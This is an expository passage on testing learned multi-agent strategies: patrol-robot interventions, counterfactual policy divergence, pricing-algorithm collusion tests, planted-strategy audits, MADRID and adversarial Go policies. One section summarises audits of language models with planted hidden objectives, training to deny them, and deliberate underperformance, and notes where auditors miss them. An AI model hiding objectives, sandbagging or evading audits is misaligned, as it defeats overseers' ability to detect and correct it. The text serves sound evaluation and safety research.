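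The staging can go wrong too. If the robots stay both times, the member of staff may not have looked like an intruder. The owners can check by staging the intruder and the moving teammate together, which should make the robots leave as they did in the recordings. Holding two robots still is unusual and may itself affect the others, so the owners should also try it on a night with no intruder. If robot 1 can still use its radio, robots 3 and 4 may leave because of its message, which the owners would mistake for a reaction to the intruder.

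In a simulator, the owners can replay the same night with the same random numbers and change only the intruder or the teammate. With real robots, they have to run the test on several nights. If robots 3 and 4 stay every night of a ten-night test, their chance of leaving on such a night could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Placing each cook alone

Mao and Perrault tested a claimed strategy by removing a teammate in the kitchen where one cook mostly loaded onions and the other mostly waited. The cooks could be dividing the labor, with the waiting cook stepping in when needed, or one cook could be doing all the work. If the team's soups depended on both cooks, neither should deliver any alone. One cook delivered 4 soups alone and the other delivered 2, and Mao and Perrault conclude that the team's reward overstates its cooperation.

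The test shows that neither cook needs the other, but it doesn't rule out that they help each other. The pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode on average, more than either cook delivered alone, so the waiting cook may have contributed something. A decision that Mao and Perrault print from this kitchen shows that both cooks can reach the same two pots, so one could finish a soup the other had started without passing anything over a counter. A cook may also play worse alone because its prompt normally describes where its partner is and what the partner is holding. A cleaner test would leave the partner in the kitchen and force it to wait. If the working cook still delivered about seven soups, the partner would be contributing almost nothing.

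Mao and Perrault also trained a team in a layout called Forced Coordination, where one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so the cooks have to pass onions across a counter. The trained team delivered 7.57 soups on average, and each cook alone delivered none. Mao and Perrault treat this contrast as direct evidence of coordination. But no cook could deliver soup alone in this kitchen, however well trained, so the zeros add little and the 7.57 soups are the better evidence. An analyst can take reward as a sign of cooperation only where the task can't be done alone.

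### How much one object matters to a player

An analyst can move a single object and measure how much an agent's policy changes, whereas removing a teammate changes many things at once. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure as *counterfactual policy divergence* (CPD) in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, which studied simulated football players with simple round bodies. At every step, they replaced part of a player's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten valid alternatives and computed the KL divergence between the action distributions.

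The ball's position had the largest effect. The effect of the other players stayed level until about 5 billion steps of training and then grew, as the players began to spread out instead of all chasing the ball. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's.

This procedure doesn't work for a player with memory, because its action also depends on what it remembers from before the change. The humanoid players do have memory, so Liu and colleagues measured their CPD only at the first time step of a match, with the memory in a random initial state. For a policy $\pi$ and an object $b$,

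$$\mathrm{CPD}(\pi,b)=\mathbb{E}_{s_b}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_{b'}\mid s_b}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(s_{b'}))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\phi(s_b))\big)\big]\Big].$$

Here $s_b$ is a starting state and $\phi$ turns a state into the player's observation. The state $s_{b'}$ is the same except that object $b$ has a new random position on the pitch. The researchers could change an object's velocity instead of its position.

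After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate, and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. After 80 billion steps, the ball's effect was less than 5 times the teammate's and 10 times either opponent's. This fits the behavioral statistics, which show that the players first crowd around the ball and later divide up the work.

The ratios make the differences in behavior look larger than they are. If the policies are normal distributions with a fixed spread, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the average action, so a ratio of 40 means that the ball shifted the action about 6 times as far as the teammate did, and a ratio of 5 means a little over twice as far.

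CPD also doesn't show the direction of a change in policy. In the staged kicking test, the humanoid players at first sent the ball away from their teammate more often than toward it, and later slightly favored the teammate's side. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early players were trying not to obstruct each other. Moving the teammate would change the policy at both stages. So CPD can identify the objects that matter, but the analyst then has to watch what the agent does when those objects move.

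In one such test, from the 2019 experiment, the researchers placed two opponents in front of a player with the ball and a teammate on its left or right. After 5 billion steps of training, the player dribbled regardless of where the teammate stood, and the team completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with it on the other. After 80 billion steps, the direction of play depended on where the teammate was. The team completed 76 and 56 passes, and interceptions had fallen from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

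### When the altered situation could never occur

CPD has the same weakness as SND, since the altered situation may be unlike any the agent has encountered. If the owners edit robot 3's observation so that robot 4 appears to be standing on the roof, a large KL divergence may have no bearing on how robot 3 behaves on real nights.

Using valid positions doesn't fully solve this, because ordinary parts of an observation can form an unusual combination. For example, the ball may appear at one end of the pitch while two players at the other end are turning to fight for it. The humanoid version mostly avoids the problem because matches start with the ball and players at random positions in the central part of the pitch, so moving one object usually produces another possible start. But the new position can be anywhere on the pitch, so some altered starts would not occur in training.

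Restricting the test to the first time step also means it measures how much a teammate matters before anyone has touched the ball, which may differ from how much it matters in the middle of an attack. For the patrol robots, the owners could take the replacement positions from other recorded nights when robot 3 was in a similar place at a similar time. This keeps the test realistic, but it can't cover combinations that never occurred, such as an intruder in the north with both northern robots standing still. The owners have to stage those, though they may be unfamiliar to the robots.

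### Forcing one seller to cut its price

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used an intervention to study whether two pricing algorithms were colluding. The algorithms sold similar products in a simulated market. Each maximized its own profit and couldn't communicate with the other, and both learned to charge high prices.

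The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits $Q(s,p)$ for every price $p$ in every state $s$. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there were 225 states. After charging $p$, earning profit $\pi$ and reaching a new state $s'$, the algorithm updates one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Big].$$

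The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each new result counts, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm tries random prices constantly at first and then less and less often. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest estimate.

The algorithms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned over competitive pricing. They may have been colluding, with each keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut. Or neither may have learned that a cut would be profitable.

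The explanations predict different results if one seller cuts its price. With the demand and costs in the experiment, each seller earns 0.338 per period when both charge the monopoly price of 1.93, and 0.223 when both charge the competitive price of 1.47. If only one charges 1.47, it earns 0.368. If the rival doesn't respond, the seller that cut its price gains 0.03 in every period. If the rival also cuts its price for one period before both return to the high price, the first seller gains 0.03 in the first period and loses 0.115 in the second.

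After the algorithms had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue with their learned strategies. They repeated this in 1,000 sessions. The rival cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3% to 4% on average. Cuts that lasted five periods had similar effects.

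After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this fits punishment but not a mechanical return to the old prices, in which prices would only rise. They also ran algorithms that couldn't collude. Those without memory, which can't punish, priced close to the competitive level. Those that put little weight on future profits, and so had little to lose from punishment, earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

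### Whether the rival was punishing anyone

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show that the same price pattern after a forced cut can come from strategies that are not collusive. In a version with only two prices, they also found that many of the high prices did not depend on collusive strategies. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced prices up instead of down and found that this also set off price wars. Raising a price is hardly cheating, so it's odd for a rival to punish it.

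A simple habit could produce much of this. At the start of learning, each algorithm's table is set as if the rival priced at random, and the best price against such a rival is about 1.58. Suppose an algorithm has learned to charge its usual high price after the usual pair of prices, and something near 1.58 after any other pair. It would respond with a low price to a forced cut of any size, and also to a price rise. The published results look similar. When the usual price was 1.78, the rival charged about 1.54 after a cut of any size, and the algorithm that had made the cut charged between about 1.55 and 1.58.

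This habit would also explain why small cuts led to further cuts, but that is only a conjecture. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random experiments alone would revise each table entry about 20 times, after which its starting value has little effect. But many of those revisions would have come early, while the rival was still pricing mostly at random.

A price cut is unprofitable whether the rival is punishing it or following a habit, so neither seller has a reason to make one. That may be all a competition authority needs to know. But the forced cut alone doesn't show that the algorithms have learned to punish cheating. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply that some standard collusive strategies also punish price rises, although they admit it's puzzling that algorithms would learn this by trial and error.

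### High prices from poor exploration

Critics have also argued that the high prices come from algorithms that stop experimenting too soon. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, show that apparent collusion can result from imperfect exploration. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, present evidence that more sophisticated algorithms may compete harder.

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues tested pricing algorithms that had no memory, and so no way to collude, in a market where each unit cost 1 and buyers would pay up to 2. Algorithms that tried prices at random ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other algorithms started with estimates of each price's profit that were far too high, and tried each price until its estimate had come down. These algorithms settled on prices well above cost.

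The researchers then applied the forced price cut. The algorithms punished it when they had experimented at random, had memory and gave weight to future profits, but not when their high prices came from inflated starting estimates. This is good evidence for the test, since the researchers knew in advance which algorithms could not be colluding. But the evidence covers only one kind of learning failure, and a habit of charging low prices in unfamiliar states would still look like punishment.

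Evidence from the last two years is mixed on whether pricing algorithms sustain high prices through punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once experimentation ends, and gives a lower bound on how likely this is. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing programs can also reach high prices without threats or punishment. However, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough for the strategies to be read directly, and finds that Q-learning algorithms do learn to punish price deviations.

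The most successful algorithms in that study follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a seller keeps its price after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Suppose there are two prices and one seller is forced to cut from the high price to the low one. That seller earns more and stays low, while its rival earns less and cuts too. Both then earn little, so both return to the high price. A short price war followed by recovery can therefore come from a rule that depends only on the seller's own results.

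A single forced price cut also tests only one way of exploiting the rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes keeping one algorithm's strategy fixed and retraining the other against it. The retrained algorithm learned to exploit a colluding opponent, using a strategy more complex than a one-time price cut. This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that the trained algorithms could hardly be exploited, although differences between the experiments may explain the discrepancy.

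The patrol robots' owners could use retraining in the same way, by keeping the team's policies fixed and training a simulated intruder against them. If the robots follow a moving teammate, the intruder might well learn to draw one robot away from the north gate and then enter through the south gate.

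## Checking whether the analysis would have found an unwanted strategy

A forced price cut or a staged intruder tests a strategy that somebody already suspects, but the owners of the patrol robots also worry about strategies that nobody has thought of. Suppose their analysts count events, measure roles, cluster the nights, stage a few interventions and find nothing objectionable. The team may have no unwanted strategy, or the analysts may have missed it. To judge how much to trust that result, the owners need to know how often the same analysis finds an unwanted strategy in teams that have one. They can also search for situations in which their own team would behave badly, instead of waiting for them to appear in the recordings.

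### Planting the abandoned gate

Suppose the owners train 20 new patrol teams, each from a different seed. For ten of the teams, chosen at random, they add a second reward that the robots earn when all four gather at a gate where an alarm has sounded. The owners then sound alarms in the simulator to check that each of these ten teams abandons the other gate and that the remaining ten teams don't. Without this check, a team that failed to learn the unwanted strategy despite the added reward would count as a miss for the analysts.

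Someone who takes no part in the analysis numbers the teams and hands them over with 1,000 recorded nights each. The analysts don't know what the strategy is or how many teams have it. For each team, they write down whether they found a strategy that the owners would reject, and describe any they found. The owners compare the descriptions with the key, using a rule they fixed beforehand. They might decide that "the robots sometimes crowd together" doesn't count but "they leave the south gate when the north alarm sounds" does.

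If the analysts find the strategy in 7 of the 10 planted teams, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 35% to 93%. If the true rate were 35%, they would find the strategy in seven or more teams only 2.5% of the time, and if the true rate were 93%, they would find it in seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If they found it in 70 of 100 planted teams, the interval would run from 60% to 79%.

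The test includes ten clean teams because analysts who objected to every team would find all the planted strategies. Suppose the analysts accuse eight teams, seven with planted strategies and one clean. Their false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval from 0.3% to 45%. Someone who picked eight teams at random would include seven or more of the planted ones only about 1% of the time, so the analysts are clearly not guessing, even though their detection and false-alarm rates are both imprecise.

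The calculation treats the ten planted teams as ten independent trials. But an analyst who discovers the abandoned gate in team 4 will look for it in teams 5 to 20 and find it more easily than an analyst who studies only one team. The owners can avoid this by giving each team to a different analyst, or by planting a different strategy in each team.

The detection rate also depends on the recordings. If an alarm sounds on one night in 500, about 14% of the teams will have no alarm in their 1,000 nights, so their recordings can't show the strategy.

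### Four football teams with names

Training 20 teams takes a lot of compute. A test that needs less uses teams whose behavior somebody has already described, as the pursuit-evasion study did with its scripted pursuers. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) used four football policies that another group had trained, named for their styles of play, and released in 2024. Each policy played five full matches against itself. The table gives the mean count per match and the standard deviation.

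| Policy | Completed passes | Possession regained | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive passer | 116.0 ± 28.0 | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 7.2 ± 4.7 |
| Flank pass | 70.2 ± 14.8 | 35.6 ± 4.0 | 9.4 ± 7.2 |
| Group pressure | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 91.6 ± 13.2 | 10.6 ± 8.6 |
| Offensive passer | 49.2 ± 21.5 | 40.8 ± 4.4 | 23.6 ± 12.0 |

An analyst who saw these counts without the names could probably identify the group-pressure team, which wins the ball back far more often than the others and hardly passes. The defensive passer would also be fairly easy to identify. The other two are harder, because the flank-pass team completes more passes than the offensive passer, and the counts don't record where on the pitch passes go. The offensive passer shoots more, but its lead over the next team is only about twice the standard error, so another five matches might not show it as clearly.

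These policies would make a good test for a clustering method or a role measure, since most of the expected answer is known in advance. They don't yet provide a detection rate, because Poupart and colleagues didn't give them to analysts who didn't know the names. Each name is also somebody's summary of a style, so an analyst who disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

Poupart and colleagues used the teams to try out a way of changing a trained policy temporarily, and this could make planting cheaper. They choose a behavior, such as completed passes, and score recorded matches by it. Then they compute a vector

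$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_t-b(o_t))\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation of a layer inside the policy network, $G_t$ is the score that followed action $a_t$, and $b(o_t)$ is the typical score after observation $o_t$. The gradient gives the change in $h$ that would make the action more likely, so $v$ points toward actions that led to more passes than usual. During a match, the researchers add $\alpha v$ to the activation. They can strengthen the effect by raising $\alpha$ and remove it by setting $\alpha$ to zero, and the policy's own weights never change.

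Such a vector raised the group-pressure team's completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match. An owner could use the same method to plant a strategy at several strengths and find out how strong it has to be before the analysts notice. But the method can fail. A passing vector built from the flank-pass team's own matches reduced that team's completed passes from 70 to 28. An owner who didn't check the vector's effect would have been testing analysts on a strategy that hadn't been planted.

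### Audits of language models with planted behaviors

Researchers have run the planting test more often on single language models than on teams. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score language models' answers. They gave it to four groups of researchers who didn't know this, and three of the groups found the hidden objective. The fourth could send prompts to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Three successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four groups studied the same model.

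In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much larger by using an AI agent as the analyst. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained four models for each behavior, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gives 56 models. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then wrote ten guesses at the planted behavior. Another language model judged whether any of them was correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

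With ordinary chat as its only tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings of plain text, collected the target model's continuations, and showed them all to the agent. Tools that read the target model's internal activations helped less, and one that tried to steer the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, either because it seldom called them or because it couldn't tell the evidence from noise. So an owner can't judge an analysis's detection rate by the quality of its tools.

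The average also combines behaviors with very different detection rates. With chat alone, the agent recognized models that favored animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but recognized models that deferred too much to users in only 17 of 64. When the agent could also read summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program had held with the model, it recognized them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. An owner who planted only the animal-welfare behavior would conclude that the audit almost always works with chat alone and that the summaries make it worse.

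Each overall percentage comes from 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviors, so it is less precise than the number of runs suggests. The rate for a fifteenth behavior could lie anywhere in the range seen across those 14. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, and an owner who received ten suspicions would have to investigate all of them. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

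False alarms are a problem when the analyst has no list of candidate strategies. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language model acting as auditor read samples of another model's answers and either briefly described that model's hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. In one condition, where the questioned model was told not to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without a quirk had none, and usually named a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. Its correct answers could also be incomplete. For a model that withheld information from users who might harm animals, the auditor typically reported that the model advocated for animal welfare. That identifies the topic but misses the withholding, which an owner would object to.

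That experiment also shows how easily knowledge of the answer can leak into a blind test. The auditor didn't know the quirk, but for some of the models the researchers had saved several checkpoints and chose the one that confessed its true quirk most often. The owner of a suspect team can't choose a checkpoint this way, because they don't know what the true quirk is.

### One method, two detection rates

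*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) handles false alarms better, by fixing their rate in advance. It aims to detect models that deliberately underperform on a test. Its method, taken from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then computes how well the model's pattern of answers fits its estimated ability. The paper sets the threshold so that the method flags 10% of 171 genuine models, and the detection rate is the share of planted underperformers flagged at that threshold.

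In the simplest version of the experiment, the method flagged 10 of 11 models that underperformed on selected questions, but only 2 of 11 that underperformed uniformly. That 18% is hardly above the method's 10% false positive rate. Uniform underperformance is probably harder to detect because a model that does worse on everything looks just like a weaker model, whereas one that fails selected questions has an unusual pattern of answers. The intervals for the two detection rates (59% to nearly 100%, and 2% to 52%) don't overlap, so the difference is probably real despite the small numbers.

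Similarly, an analysis of the patrol robots might easily find a team that leaves the south gate on alarm nights but miss one that guards both gates a little carelessly every night. A single detection rate would hide this difference, so the owners should plant several kinds of unwanted strategy and report the rate for each. Ten clean teams would also be too few for a threshold like this one, because the 10% point would depend on a single team.

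### Why a planted strategy may be easier to find

The owners are mainly worried about a strategy that arose in training without anyone intending it. The detection rate measured on teams with planted strategies probably overstates how often the analysis would find an unintended one.

People can only plant strategies they have thought of, and the analysts are likely to think of similar ones. Nobody at OpenAI would have planted box surfing in the hide-and-seek agents, because nobody there knew that the simulator allowed it. Planted strategies also tend to show up often, because the owners have to confirm that the planting worked and will favor versions that are easy to observe. A strategy that arose by itself may appear on 8 nights in 1,000.

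Planting a behavior can also leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviors by training models either on example conversations or on invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. The best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, while its gains on conversation-trained models were small and largely disappeared under the stricter training. The researchers cite earlier work that used simple techniques to recover the content of the training documents from some document-trained models. An analyst can thus find traces of the planting instead of the behavior, and a strategy learned from the ordinary reward would not leave those traces. Similarly, a patrol team that learned about alarms from a separate reward late in training may react to them in an unnaturally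 abrupt way.

Planting an unwanted strategy can also make the test too hard. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the planted behavior, but a robot team that abandons a gate has usually had no reason to hide it.

A more realistic test lets the strategy arise through training, as the one the owners fear would. The owners could build a simulator with a flaw, for example one in which intruders always attack the gate where the alarm sounds, and train 30 teams in it with the ordinary reward. Abandoning the other gate doesn't lower the reward in that simulator, so some of the teams will probably learn to do it and others won't. The owners can find out which teams learned it by running alarm nights that the analysts never see. They can't choose how many teams will have the strategy, and they may need to train many to get enough.

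### Searching for bad situations with MADRID

Planting an unwanted strategy tests the analysts on teams other than the owners' own. To learn more about their own team, the owners can search for situations that bring out an unwanted strategy. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, a team of football agents. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest known team in its simulator, where each side has ten learned players and a scripted goalkeeper.

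In MADRID, a situation is a starting position for all 20 outfield players and the ball. The method searches for situations in which another team would do better than TiZero. It uses 51 comparison teams, made up of 48 checkpoints from TiZero's training and three scripted teams.

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells. Each comparison team gets its own copy of this grid, so there are 8,160 slots, and each slot holds at most one situation. A situation belongs to the cell where the ball starts.
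2. Fill some of the slots with random situations.
3. Pick a stored situation and mutate it by shifting the players and the ball by small random amounts.
4. Play the new situation with the comparison team against TiZero, then with TiZero against itself. Each game stops after a goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. Repeat both games four times and average.
5. Compute the score. If it is higher than the score in the slot where the new situation belongs, or if that slot is empty, store the new situation there. Go back to step 3.

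The score is an estimate of regret, which is how much worse a team does than the best possible team would do in its place:

$$\tilde r = V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

Here $\theta$ is the situation, $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is the comparison team. $V$ is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. The regret is 1 if the comparison team scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, and 2 if TiZero also concedes there. The search found one position with an average regret of 1.75. The best possible football team isn't known, so the comparison teams give only a lower bound on the regret. A mistake that all 51 of them also make has a regret of 0, so MADRID can't detect it.

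Each situation competes only with others in its own grid slot, so the search looks for the worst case in every part of the pitch rather than collecting many versions of the same mistake. Mutating stored situations lets the search improve on them. When Samvelyan and colleagues drew each new situation from scratch instead, the search kept up at first and then fell behind. With purely random situations and no stored grid, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero usually plays better than the comparison teams. An analyst who tested TiZero only from random positions would therefore have concluded that the team was sound.

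In about 90% of the situations that MADRID stored, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. The researchers watched the situations where TiZero did worst. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and its players sometimes shot into their own goal. They often shot from a narrow angle instead of moving the ball to a better position, or kept it when a teammate was better placed. Because they always sprint and mostly defend by blocking, an opponent who walked slowly with the ball could get past three of them and score. This defensive weakness would be hard to find in TiZero's own matches, where every player on both sides sprints.

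Luck has probably inflated some of the stored scores. Suppose the comparison team and TiZero each score one time in five from some position, so the true regret is 0. Over four repetitions, the measured regret would still be 0.5 or more about 9% of the time. The search tries many situations and keeps those with the highest scores, so it collects lucky ones. Owners should replay each stored situation with fresh random numbers before trusting its score. Luck doesn't explain the passes to offside players, which anyone can see in the recordings.

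The altered positions can be unrealistic, as with counterfactual policy divergence, so the patrol robots' owners could limit the mutations to positions the robots can reach in an ordinary night.

The owners would also have to change the score, because regret detects only strategies that lose reward, and leaving a gate empty loses none on a quiet night. The search might still find a night when an intruder takes advantage of the empty gate, but it would work faster if the score were the number of minutes that a gate stands empty. The grid could be the hour of the night by the place where the alarm sounds. This search would find only the strategy that the owners named, so it would miss a team that guards both gates and lets the intruder climb the fence.

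*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* applies the idea to single language models. The situations are prompts, the mutations change their wording, and the search collects many different prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers. Language-model teams would be a natural next target, with the content of teammates' messages as one axis of the grid.

### Two testers and twelve hours

People can also search for weaknesses. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for them in their capture-the-flag agents. The testers played as a team and could talk to each other. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of their games against a pair of agents and drew 6%, with a different map each game. By itself, this result would suggest that the agents had no weakness that two skilled people could find in twelve hours.

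But the same testers also played on one complex map that stayed the same, and after six hours they were winning there consistently. They did this by, in effect, characterizing the agents' strategy. After noticing that the agents preferred certain routes, they mapped those routes, and one tester guided the other around them to capture the flag.

The same agents produced both outcomes, so the testers' win rate was low on changing maps because they had no time to learn the routes on each new map, not because the agents had lost their habits. For the patrol robots, the fixed map is the relevant case, because an intruder can watch the same compound for weeks.

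### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

An opponent that learns can try far more strategies than two people can in twelve hours. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained one against a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The trained opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs beat it easily.

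*Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the opponent wins. It places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has built. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger, and it still estimates a high chance of winning even after the ring is lost. Human experts can learn this cyclic attack and win with it without a computer's help. The attack also works on other strong Go programs that the opponent had no access to during training.

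KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training gave it little reason to learn about rings of this kind. An analyst who studied a million of its self-play games would have seen excellent Go and could have missed this weakness. A patrol team trained against only one kind of intruder could likewise perform well in training and still have a weakness against other kinds.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether three defenses could remove the weakness. First, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the cyclic attack to its training games. Second, the researchers put a program through nine rounds of training against the latest opponent, and in each round they then trained a new opponent against it. Third, they built a program with a different type of neural network. The defended programs did well against the old attack,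 and KataGo, with the added examples, stopped losing to the original opponent altogether.

All three defenses failed against newly trained opponents. The table shows how often these opponents beat two of the defended programs. The search column gives the number of positions the program examines before each move, and 64 is already enough for superhuman play. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same experiments.

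| Defended program | New opponent | Search per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic attack from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
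| After nine rounds | Cyclic attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for nothing and can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. The program with the different network lost to cyclic attacks too. The separately trained opponent in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat.

More search helps the defender, and the May 2024 version of KataGo loses less often than the undefended one did. But someone who had checked each defense by replaying the original attack would have concluded that the problem was solved. Human players see the rings in the different attacks as minor variations and find them equally easy to defend against, yet the programs didn't generalize from one to the next. So when the patrol robots' owners retrain their team to stop leaving the south gate, they should train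 a new simulated intruder against the retrained team instead of reusing the old one.

### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

If the owners find one bad night, they know the strategy exists, but they may also want to know how often it would occur. Suppose an alarm sounds on one night in 1,000, and the robots abandon a gate on one in ten of those nights and never on other nights. The strategy then occurs on one night in 10,000, and a simulation of 1,000 ordinary nights has only about a 10% chance of showing it.

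The owners can instead simulate nights on which the alarm sounds half the time, and correct for the difference afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the probability of night $x$ in real life, $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulation, and $f(x)$ is 1 when the robots abandon a gate and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}.$$

Of 1,000 simulated nights, about 500 have an alarm, and the robots abandon a gate on about 50 of them. Each of these nights gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. This is the correct rate, although 1,000 nights simulated at the normal alarm rate of 0.001 would usually include no abandoned gate.

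The owners could do this only because they already suspected alarms. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) propose a way to find dangerous situations automatically. They train a model to predict failures using records from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They then test the final agent mostly in situations where the model predicts failure. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures and estimated their rate many times faster than ordinary testing.

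The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions. That seems reasonable for a robot that falls over, but it is riskier for strategies, because training can add new ones. For example, a model trained on the first 300 million episodes of hide-and-seek would have had no examples of box surfing. The correction has a similar gap. If the simulation never produces a certain kind of night, $q(x)$ is 0 for those nights and the estimate omits them with no sign that anything is missing.

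### Listing everything a swarm could do

For very simple robots, researchers try to list every behavior that a group could produce, however it was trained. One such robot has two wheels, no memory, and one sensor that detects only whether another robot is in front of it. Its policy consists of four numbers, a speed for each wheel when the sensor detects a robot and when it doesn't. With ten possible speeds, there are 10,000 policies, and a computer can simulate a swarm with each one. By contrast, the four patrol robots had 268 million joint policies, even in the tiny version with two actions and three steps.

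The number of combinations grows quickly if the robots differ. With two types of robot, there are eight numbers and 100 million combinations. That is too many recordings to watch, so researchers use novelty search. The computer describes each swarm's behavior by a few numbers, such as the robots' average speed and how far apart they are. A behavior's novelty is its average distance from the nearest behaviors already stored. The computer keeps the most novel policies, changes them slightly and tests the new versions. At the end, a clustering algorithm groups the stored behaviors, and the researcher looks at an example from each group.

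*Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown) studies how much novelty search and clustering each contribute when the robots in a swarm differ. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues) automates the search for possible behaviors so that it doesn't depend on human feedback, and transfers results from simulation to real robots.

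A list of this kind covers more than an analysis of one team does. If no setting of the four numbers makes the swarm block a doorway, then no reward or seed can produce a swarm of these robots that does. Checking all 10,000 policies would come close to proving this for the simulated doorway. A novelty search gives weaker evidence, since it tries only some policies and can detect only the differences that its descriptive numbers record. The clustering at the end can also group a rare behavior with a common one, as happened with the eight bad patrol nights. If blocking the doorway is on the list, the owners have learned only that some swarm could do it.

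### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the owners train a simulated intruder against their patrol team for a week and it never gets in. The team may be sound, or the intruder may have learned badly. Opponents learned badly in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine rounds of Go training. They did relatively poorly against the programs they were training to beat, which made those programs look robust. The opponent from round 9 then beat all three programs, even when the programs used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues believe that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

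The owners should run the search several times, with different seeds and starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the original opponent, before it had learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to explore. If the owners start every intruder from the same trained policy, they may find the same failure repeatedly.

They can also test the search the way they tested the analysts, by running it on the ten teams with the planted strategy. If the intruder exploits the open gate in nine of those teams within a week, its failure against the real team in the same time is decent evidence that the team doesn't abandon gates in that way. If it exploits only two, that failure is weak evidence. The test applies only to weaknesses about as hard to find as the planted one.

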